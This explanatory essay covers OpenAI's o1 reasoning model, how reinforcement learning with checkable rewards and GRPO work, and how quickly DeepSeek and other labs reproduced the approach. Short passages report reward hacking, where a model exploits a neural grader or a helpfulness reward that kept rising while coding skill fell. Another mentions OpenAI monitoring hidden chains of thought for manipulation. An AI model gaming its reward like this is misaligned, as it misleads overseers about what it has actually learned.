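# Whether OpenAI's o1 Training Approach Gives a Lasting Lead, and How Long Leads Between AI Labs Last

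## What did OpenAI do with o1, and why might it have given a lasting lead?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced a language model called o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason well in writing, often at great length, before answering a question. The company released two early versions the same day, o1-preview and the smaller, faster o1-mini, and the full model followed in December. On competition mathematics and programming, o1 scored far above GPT-4o, until then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. OpenAI published the scores and a broad description of the training, but not the details. It was therefore plausible either that OpenAI would pull away from its rivals or that they would soon build something equivalent.

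### How a language model learns to reason

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large collection of writing. When it predicts badly, the training program slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers call the total arithmetic this takes training compute, and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A pretrained model writes fluently and has absorbed a lot of information. But it has learned to continue text the way people do, and people don't always follow a hard mathematics question with a correct solution.

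In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task, some procedure gives the attempt a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If people have to judge every attempt, training is slow and the judgements vary. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead. For example, a script compares the model's final number with a known solution, or runs the model's program against a set of tests.

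Suppose the task is a competition problem whose answer is 204. The model writes sixteen solutions, and a script checks the last line of each and finds 204 in three of them. The training program then makes those three solutions more probable and the other thirteen less probable. Habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result with a second method, appear more often in the rewarded solutions, so they become more common over many thousands of problems, even though nobody has marked any individual step as good or bad.

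Researchers call this page of working a chain of thought. In an October 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, o1 developer Ilge Akkaya compared it to the pencil-and-paper steps between an integral and its answer. Models could produce such text before o1. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison traced the idea to a May 2022 paper, which introduced the trick of adding "think step by step" to a question so that the model writes out steps. A model prompted this way is still imitating worked solutions from its pretraining. A reasoning model, the kind that o1 introduced, has also been trained with reinforcement learning to favour chains of thought that lead to good answers.

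Noam Brown, another of the o1 researchers, told Sequoia Capital that reasoning helps most where a correct solution is hard to produce but easy to recognise, as with a Sudoku puzzle. It helps little with a question like the capital of Bhutan, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't work it out by thinking longer. Brown said this difference was a large part of why o1 had improved most in science and mathematics.

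### What OpenAI disclosed, and what it withheld

OpenAI wrote in o1's system card (2024), a safety document published on launch day, that it had pretrained the model on public web data and open-source datasets (including "reasoning data" and scientific literature), paywalled and specialised material from partners, and datasets it had made itself. Reinforcement learning came next. In the announcement post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively, and called the process highly data-efficient. OpenAI wrote that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck.

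The model developed these habits without the researchers building in each one. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had discussed at length how to get a model to backtrack. Then, as a baseline, they tried just having it think for longer, and it began to backtrack and correct itself almost unprompted. Hunter Lightman, the third researcher in the interview, had doubted that a program that only predicts the next token would ever do this. The model that changed Lightman's mind also beat every special-purpose mathematics system the team had made.

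OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), published the following February, reports that the company trained o1 to use external tools, chiefly to write and run code in a secure environment, so that it could test and fix a program before giving an answer. OpenAI also made the finished o1 better at programming simply by resuming reinforcement learning on harder programming problems.

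OpenAI did not publish the details an imitator would most need. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article, noted at the time that the company had not disclosed the models' size, architecture or training details. OpenAI named no algorithm, described no set of training problems and gave no figure for the compute. Its new system card for the full o1, issued in December (OpenAI, 2024), repeated the general description almost word for word.

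Even the source of the reward was unclear. A developer can reward only the final answer, as in the example of 204, or can use "process supervision" and score the individual steps. According to the newsletter article, OpenAI rewarded desired reasoning steps. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source attempt at similar abilities that appeared a month after o1, also used process supervision. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, still considered four hypotheses about how o1 worked. If outsiders could not settle something so basic, OpenAI's training method was secret, at least for a while.

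### The launch results

OpenAI tested the models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. It also used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site that gives each participant a rating. These are the figures from the appendix of OpenAI's post:

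| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one sample per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote over 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one sample | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating (percentile among humans) | 808 (11th) | 1,258 (62nd) | 1,673 (89th) |

With one sample, the model answers each question once. For the majority vote it answers 64 times and the commonest answer counts. OpenAI reported a third figure for o1 on AIME, 93%, or 13.9 problems out of 15, which it got by drawing 1,000 answers to each problem and letting a separately trained scoring function pick among them. That would have put o1 among the top 500 students in the country. It is the same model as the one that scored 74%, at many times the cost per question. (For GPT-4o the body of the post gives 12%, or 1.8 problems, which matches neither of the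 appendix figures. The difference is too small to matter next to 74%.)

OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and found that o1 outscored them, the first model to do so. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". The gain over GPT-4o was also much larger in physics, where the score with one sample per question rose from 59.5% to 92.8%, than in biology, where it rose from 61.6% to 69.2%.

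*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI tested on top-division Codeforces contests from December 2023 and 2024, all later than the training data, and searched for leaked problems as a further precaution. A version of o1 with extra programming training, o1-ioi, reached a rating of 1,807. It also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the human contestants, with ten hours to solve six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

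When human trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary writing tasks. In September, customers could use only o1-preview and o1-mini, not the full o1. On AIME, o1-preview scored 44.6%, far above GPT-4o's score but below the full o1's 74%, which led the announcement.

### Two curves and what they cost

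The announcement's best-known chart had two panels. Both plotted o1's accuracy on AIME with a single sample, one against the compute that OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning, the other against inference-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while it answers. In both, the points rose along something close to a straight line. The horizontal axis, however, was logarithmic: equal distances along it stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such an axis means

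accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

where *b* is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in compute buys.

OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out the slopes from a later version that included them, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). A roughly hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that the slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, which means that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

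On the inference curve, accuracy rises 60 points when compute grows by a factor of 100, so every further ten points multiplies the cost by about 2.15, the cube root of 10. If an answer at 20% accuracy costs one cent, an answer at 30% costs a little over two cents and an answer at 80% costs a dollar. Going from 70% to 80% alone adds about 54 cents. The training curve has half the slope, so ten points there multiply the compute by about 4.6, but a developer pays for training once and for longer thinking with every question. Some of that recurring cost showed in o1-preview's prices. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reported that the model cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o.

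Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later stated the relation as a general rule. He wrote in a post, which Cyber Daily covered in February 2025, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Altman presented this as good news because the gains are predictable and continue as spending rises. But a logarithmic relation also means that each equal gain costs more than the last.

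A straight line on this kind of chart also doesn't prove that a method is clever. In an earlier essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compared o1's curve with results from brute force, in which researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Those results also looked close to straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, because otherwise it would hardly have taken so long to develop, but found little in OpenAI's published data to show by how much. So in 2024 nobody outside the company could tell how much of o1's score came from a better method and how much came from using more computing power on each answer, which a rival with money could match.

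### The case for a lasting lead, as it stood in 2024

OpenAI's lead might have lasted because it kept o1's training method secret. Brown told Sequoia Capital that o1 rested on years of research, much of which had not worked out. A competitor starting in September 2024 had the announcement but no record of the failures, and might have to repeat some of them.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. It first gave a safety reason, which was that it hoped to monitor the chain for warning signs, such as attempts to manipulate a user. This works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show the public such unpolished text. OpenAI also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" in the post, and acknowledged that hiding the chain had disadvantages. In the interview, Brown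 likened the decision to a developer's choice not to share a leading model's parameters.

Each raw chain of thought is a worked example of the behaviour OpenAI trained o1 to produce. A competitor with enough of them could train a model to imitate them and skip much of the reinforcement learning. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (2024) noted that OpenAI's terms already barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Hiding the raw chains keeps even customers who would break those terms from copying them.

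OpenAI may also have gained a lasting lead by starting to scale this approach first. Brown thought o1-preview mattered less for what it could do than for opening a new "dimension for scaling" that was still "pretty untapped". On launch day Brown wrote, in a post that *o1* (2024) reproduces, that OpenAI aimed for models that would think for hours, days or even weeks, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. In the interview Brown agreed that the idea was simple but said that simple ideas can still take years to scale, citing the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Lightman added that much of the difficulty is in the engineering needed to run new algorithms on new systems at a scale nobody has tried. Competitors can't get this kind of know-how from a blog post, so a company that has already scaled up a hundredfold or a thousandfold might keep its lead simply by continuing to scale.

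The boldest argument for a lasting lead was that each reasoning model would help train the next. When a model solves a problem, the chain of reasoning that led to the answer can serve as training data for its successor, and failed chains can serve as examples of what to avoid. *Primers • OpenAI o1*, an online study guide, called this a "data flywheel" and compared it with AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by learning from its own search. Fortune (2025) reported that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thought OpenAI might already have crossed a threshold beyond "merely cutting-edge" work that everyone else replicates. In a stronger version of the argument, the models also speed up AI research itself. It was already clear at the time that the flywheel needs a way to tell good chains from bad, which is easy for an exam problem and hard for an essay. It was also clear that any developer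 with a reasoning model can use the same method, so it protects the first developer only until a second one gets started.

### The case that knowing it works is enough

Altman gave an argument for the opposite view in December 2024, apparently while complaining about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and other competitors. "It is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works," he posted, according to *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, but it is hard to do something new without knowing whether it will work. Altman meant this as praise for those who go first, but if it is true, they should expect others to follow soon.

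Rivals learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought improves a large language model across many kinds of problem, that the improvement continues over a hundredfold increase in compute, and that longer thinking also helps. Before September 2024, a research director who proposed spending a year on this could not be sure it would work. The announcement removed most of that uncertainty, though rivals still had to find the method. The interview narrowed their search by suggesting that the method was simple, since useful habits had emerged from what Brown called a "clean, scalable approach".

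OpenAI's later results point the same way. For the informatics olympiad, engineers had built an elaborate system around o1-ioi. It generated 10,000 candidate programs for every subtask, grouped them by their behaviour on inputs the model had invented, scored the groups and submitted the most promising. OpenAI then gave the same six problems to o3, o1's successor, which was trained with far more reinforcement learning and used none of this machinery. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* records 395.64 points for o3 with 50 submissions per problem, against 213 for o1-ioi. The newer model had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the fast one. A method that improves when engineers remove its custom parts has fewer trade secrets to guard, but it does need compute.

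In July 2024, two months before o1 and half a year before DeepSeek's own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the moats that closed source creates "temporary". In the same interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. Asked whether technology could open a real gap, Liang answered that there are no secrets in it, but that "replication requires time and cost". Brown could have agreed with that, since neither camp really disputed that rivals could copy o1. They differed over how much time and money it would take, and whether OpenAI would use that time to develop something harder to copy.

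### Three ways to measure a lead

Settling that requires deciding what counts as being ahead. The frontier on a given date is the best score any released model has reached by then. Tenure is the number of days a model or developer holds that top score. Lag is the time between the leader reaching a score and a follower reaching it. The score gap is the difference in points between leader and follower on a given day.

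These can give very different pictures of the same race. Take three invented developers, A, B and C, and one benchmark on which no model had scored above 60 before day 0:

| Day | New model | Score | Top model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A1 | 70 | A1 |
| 30 | B1 | 69 | A1 |
| 100 | A2 | 72 | A2 |
| 300 | B2 | 80 | B2 |
| 400 | C1 | 70 | B2 |

Developer A has the top score for 300 days, but from day 30 until B overtakes it on day 300, the gap between them is never more than three points, which few users would notice. B takes 30 days to reach 69 points and 300 days to reach 70, so its lag depends on the score used as the threshold. A1 is the best model for only 100 days, but C takes 400 days to match it, so a model can lose the top spot quickly even when some developers take much longer to catch up with it.

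The example also shows the difference between a model's lead and a developer's. A1 leads for 100 days and A2 for 200, but developer A leads for 300 days without a break because A2 overtook A1. A company that replaces its best model every few months may never lose the lead, even though each model's tenure is short. The developer's tenure and the next developer's lag are the relevant measures of whether the o1 approach favours its inventor.

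The length of OpenAI's lead with o1 depends on whether it is counted from the model's announcement or its release. OpenAI published o1's 74% on AIME on 12 September 2024, but customers could not use the full model until December, 84 days later. A rival that released a model with the same score in mid-November would have been two months behind OpenAI's announcement but about three weeks ahead of its release. The rival would also have had to report how many samples it drew, because o1 itself scored 74%, 83% or 93% on the same fifteen questions depending on that number.

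## How quickly did other developers reproduce the method, and how?

DeepSeek put a preview of the first rival reasoning model on its website 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, before customers could use the full o1. DeepSeek-R1, which matched the full o1's scores in mathematics, followed 130 days after o1-preview, along with a paper explaining how to train such a model. By the end of February 2025, Google, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, xAI and Anthropic had reasoning models too.

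### The first followers

The table counts days from 12 September 2024. "Weights" means the model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

| Day | Date | Model | Compared with OpenAI's models | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 20 Nov 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | Level with o1-preview on two mathematics tests | Chatbot access, full chain of thought |
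| 76 | 27 Nov 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | Above o1-preview on AIME, far below it on GPQA Diamond | Weights |
| 98 | 19 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | Below o1, even after a January update | Experimental access, visible reasoning |
| 130 | 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Level with o1 on mathematics and competitive programming | Weights and a training paper |
| 130 | 20 Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | Close to o1 on AIME | A training paper |
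| 160 | 19 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | Very high on AIME 2025, by majority vote | Scores, no recipe |
| 165 | 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Slightly below o1 on AIME, above it on customer-service tasks | Commercial release, no recipe |

The three models from 2024 were previews, and none of them matched the full o1. DeepSeek (2024) claimed "o1-preview-level performance" on AIME and on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and promised to release the weights later. It gave no model card or training details at the time, according to Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model*. A week later Alibaba's Qwen team released the weights of a model that Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, thought was clearly inspired by o1. The model card, Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, warned that the model might switch languages unexpectedly or reason in circles without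 reaching an answer. DeepSeek later listed it at 50.0% on AIME 2024, above o1-preview's 44.6%, but at 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, below o1-preview's 73.3%.

Google's model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was also experimental. Google trained it to generate a "thinking process" as part of its response, according to documentation quoted in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (Willison, 2024). The January 2025 update scored 31% on SimpleBench, a test of conceptual reasoning, compared with 40% for o1, according to *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The update also ranks below both o1 and R1 on Epoch's overall index.

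Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. It reported a score of 77.5% on AIME 2024 and published its training method but did not release the weights. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 3 a month later. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) credited large-scale reinforcement learning and a computing cluster with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Grok 3's headline score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 came from a majority vote over 64 samples. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* also gives the score without the vote, 77.3%. The 2025 exam has different questions, so neither score can be compared with o1's scores on the 2024 exam.

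Anthropic deliberately put less effort into competition mathematics and more into practical work, according to Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race*. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam when it could run several lines of reasoning in parallel, against 83.3% for o1. On simulated retail customer service, it scored 81.2% without extended reasoning, against 73.5% for o1. On the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that the only big model families he could think of that still lacked an official reasoning model were Mistral's and Meta's Llama.

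Measured on AIME, the lag behind the full o1 was 130 days from OpenAI's announcement of the score, or 46 days from the model's general release in December. Neither figure measures how long it takes to copy o1 from scratch, because OpenAI had probably finished much of the work before the announcement, and the followers had already done related work. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek researchers published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues recall in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that every major lab was publishing research on inference-time compute by mid-2024.

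Release dates also don't show when a company first got the method working. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites in a footnote a word-of-mouth report, which it finds believable, that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If the report is right, Anthropic took about two weeks to replicate the method and then about five months to turn it into a product.

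### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning with no examples

DeepSeek released its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with the model in January, and Nature published a revised version that September. The paper describes two models, the simpler of which, R1-Zero, DeepSeek built to find out what reinforcement learning would do by itself.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. Developers normally follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a set of good answers, but DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning. In a short template, it instructed the model to write its reasoning between two tags and then give an answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.

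The reward came from two rules, one that checked the answer and one that checked that the reasoning was between the tags. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a script could compare it with the known solution, and for programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek's reasoning problems included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 17,000 competitive programming problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

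DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the answers because it had found that, in long training runs, a model tends to discover what such a grader wrongly rewards and produce more of it. This problem is called reward hacking. A script that compares the model's boxed final answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit.

To turn rewards into parameter changes, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO does without the second model and instead compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the model writes *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of answer *i* is

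*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the *G* rewards) / (standard deviation of the *G* rewards)

The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise this objective, averaged over questions:

*J* = average over the *G* answers of [ min( *ρ*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*ᵢ ) − *β* × *D*ᵢ ]

*ρ*ᵢ is the probability of answer *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the older version that generated it. A value of 1.1 means the answer has become 10% more probable. The clip function replaces any *ρ*ᵢ outside the range from 1 − *ε* to 1 + *ε* with the nearest end of that range. *D*ᵢ is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. It equals *x* − log *x* − 1, where *x* is the answer's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current model. The constant *ε* sets the width of the clipping range, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty.

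### One GRPO update by hand

The model writes sixteen solutions to the earlier problem (DeepSeek also used sixteen per question), and three of them end in the correct answer, 204. If we ignore the format rule, the rewards are three ones and thirteen zeros. Their mean is 3/16, or 0.1875, and their standard deviation is √(0.1875 × 0.8125), about 0.390.

| Solutions | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
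|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ending in 204 | 1 | (1 − 0.1875) / 0.390 = +2.08 | More probable |
| 13 ending in something else | 0 | (0 − 0.1875) / 0.390 = −0.48 | Less probable |

Every *ρ* equals 1 before the first adjustment, so the objective weights each correct solution a little over four times as heavily as each wrong one. The totals balance because 3 × 2.08 and 13 × 0.48 both come to about 6.24. Each solution gets a single advantage, so the program reinforces a useless detour if the solution containing it happens to reach 204. Those accidents should roughly cancel out over many thousands of solutions.

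The clip keeps the program from changing too much in response to one batch. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and a correct solution has already become 1.3 times as probable. Its unclipped term is 1.3 × 2.08, or 2.70, and its clipped term is 1.2 × 2.08, or 2.50. The objective uses the smaller term, which no longer grows with *ρ*, so making this solution even more probable would not raise the objective. For a wrong solution, the incentive to lower its probability ends once that probability has fallen by a fifth.

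The drift penalty was weak. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the experiment, DeepSeek set *β* to 0.001. If the model was twice as likely as the reference copy to produce a solution, the penalty was only about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 2.08. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The model could therefore change a lot from its starting version.

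Under the same formula, if fifteen of the sixteen solutions are correct, each correct one gets only +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. If all sixteen are right, or all sixteen wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds now and then. V3-Base met that condition, with a starting score of 15.6% on AIME 2024, or about two and a half correct solutions in sixteen.

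A rival could probably have achieved results similar to DeepSeek's with an algorithm other than GRPO. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a smaller model and found PPO considerably worse at its usual settings but nearly as good after careful tuning of one parameter. GRPO did save computing power and effort.

### What reinforcement learning did to R1-Zero

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one sample per problem, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 samples. (The version in Nature reports a single-sample score of 77.9%.) OpenAI had reported 74.4% and 83.3% for o1 in September. R1-Zero was still well behind o1 in programming, scoring 50.0% against 63.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems.

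R1-Zero's chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly occurred in the early stages, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Noam Brown had reported the same kind of unprompted backtracking at OpenAI. With R1-Zero, outsiders could read the training rules and see that none of them required backtracking.

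DeepSeek had also tried two more elaborate methods that outsiders suspected OpenAI had used for o1, process supervision and tree search, and gave up on both. Process supervision scores each step of the model's reasoning. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the automatic grader. Tree search like AlphaGo's explores many possible continuations, but text has far more of them than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to judge which ones to explore.

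DeepSeek had to work through some failures of its own, but still released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. This is some evidence against the argument that OpenAI's unpublished failures would protect it. DeepSeek also published its failures, which helps the next developer avoid them.

### What R1 added

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed languages, often within one answer. For R1, the model meant for users, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

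1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long chains of thought. It got them largely by sampling R1-Zero, keeping solutions that were correct and readable, and having people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style.
2. It applied the same reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read and the scores slightly worse.
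3. It drew several answers per question from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and the like, and then fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on the whole set.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered every kind of request. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

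In the fourth stage, DeepSeek used the neural graders it had kept out of R1-Zero, because a script cannot check whether a letter, for example, is well written. In one training run with the helpfulness grader, however, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces fell.

This work brought R1 to 79.8% on AIME 2024. R1 scored 64 points higher than V3-Base, and 55 of those points came from the basic procedure used to train R1-Zero. The remaining work was mostly aimed at making the model's output readable and the model useful for other tasks.

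### Did R1 really match o1?

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024:

| Benchmark | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
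| GPQA Diamond | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek had an o1 score. The difference on AIME, a fifteen-question exam, is less than a tenth of a question, so it is a tie. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it could not easily access o1 from mainland China. Small differences in either direction therefore mean little.

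The sizable 17-point gap on SimpleQA probably reflects the facts each company's model learned in pretraining rather than how well it learned to reason, because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Results from outside tests are mixed. Four days after its release, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Cloutier and colleagues later ran the models on a set of benchmarks they chose, including Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very obscure expert questions, and found R1 12.1 points behind at the start. An update to R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. So the 130-day figure holds for mathematics and contest programming, but DeepSeek needed about twice as long for a broader set of tasks.

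### What R1 cost

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4×10²⁵ for o1. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pretraining. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects the compute used to pretrain the two base models, and DeepSeek's came out seven months after OpenAI's. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was more efficient than OpenAI's, and if OpenAI used a lot of compute for that stage, the real ratio is larger.

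News reports gave $5.6 million as the cost of training DeepSeek's models, but that was DeepSeek's figure for the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on. Kowatek's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI was ‘on the wrong side of history’* repeats the figure, adds that total development had probably cost much more, and notes that Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

For the reasoning stages DeepSeek later published a separate account:

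| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The R1-Zero run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for a little over eight days. The table leaves out V3, salaries, earlier trial runs on a smaller model, and the failed experiments with step scoring and tree search. The $2 is an assumed rental price, and a company that wants 512 such chips available whenever it has an idea must usually own them or commit to them for much longer than eight days. Epoch AI says many of the claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

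The reasoning stage cost $294,000, which added about 5% to the cost of V3's final run. A developer that already had a strong pretrained model could therefore add reasoning for very little, at least at the scale of January 2025. Without such a model, the cost was far higher, and the R1 paper did not reduce it.

### Did the followers just copy o1's outputs?

Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) reported that OpenAI alleged DeepSeek might have stolen its intellectual property. DeepSeek was suspected of using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If followers can only imitate a model that already exists, they will always need the leader's next model before they can make theirs, and the leader can slow them down by guarding its outputs. Guarding them does little if followers can produce the reasoning themselves.

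The hidden chain of thought is evidence that rivals did not simply copy o1. A rival could collect o1's summaries and final answers, but those leave out the false starts and corrections that make up most of a long chain. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, o1's final answer adds nothing, because the trainer already has the solution.

R1-Zero is even better evidence, if DeepSeek described it truthfully. DeepSeek gave it no example solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, from o1 or any other source. DeepSeek then made the first training examples for R1 from R1-Zero's answers. OpenAI had little to gain from crediting DeepSeek, but Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote on X in late January that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

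The weak point in DeepSeek's account is the pretrained model. DeepSeek acknowledges in the revised paper that some of the web pages it collected contain many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such text on purpose. V3's outputs had drawn attention in December 2024 for identifying the model as ChatGPT. Some of V3's skill at writing worked solutions may well come from OpenAI's models, and as the GRPO arithmetic shows, a model that starts with a few more correct answers learns faster. But DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, two months before o1-preview came out. Any OpenAI text in the training data by then came from ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on the same exam.

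Microsoft's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a cleaner test. The company's AI team pretrained a model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material. It added no text generated by language models and tried to remove AI-written pages from the material it collected. It then applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces, and used nothing from other companies' models at any stage. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. Its accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as in OpenAI's 2024 chart.

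Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can therefore produce strong reasoning in a model that was not trained on another model's reasoning, so copying is not necessary. Microsoft's result is weaker evidence of how quickly others can reproduce the method, because it came 21 months after o1, when the team could read DeepSeek's paper and many others. Microsoft also acknowledges in its report that distillation is the faster way to acquire abilities. As a major investor in OpenAI with a licence to its technology, Microsoft is an unusual outsider, and it could have gained know-how without using any model outputs.

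Copying became much easier after 20 January 2025, because R1 displayed its whole chain of thought and anyone could run it. DeepSeek trained several small models on R1's answers with good results, and by 2026 Anthropic was accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs. For the first replications, though, OpenAI's announcement probably helped more than o1's outputs, because DeepSeek learned from it that the approach would work.

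### What Altman said about the lead

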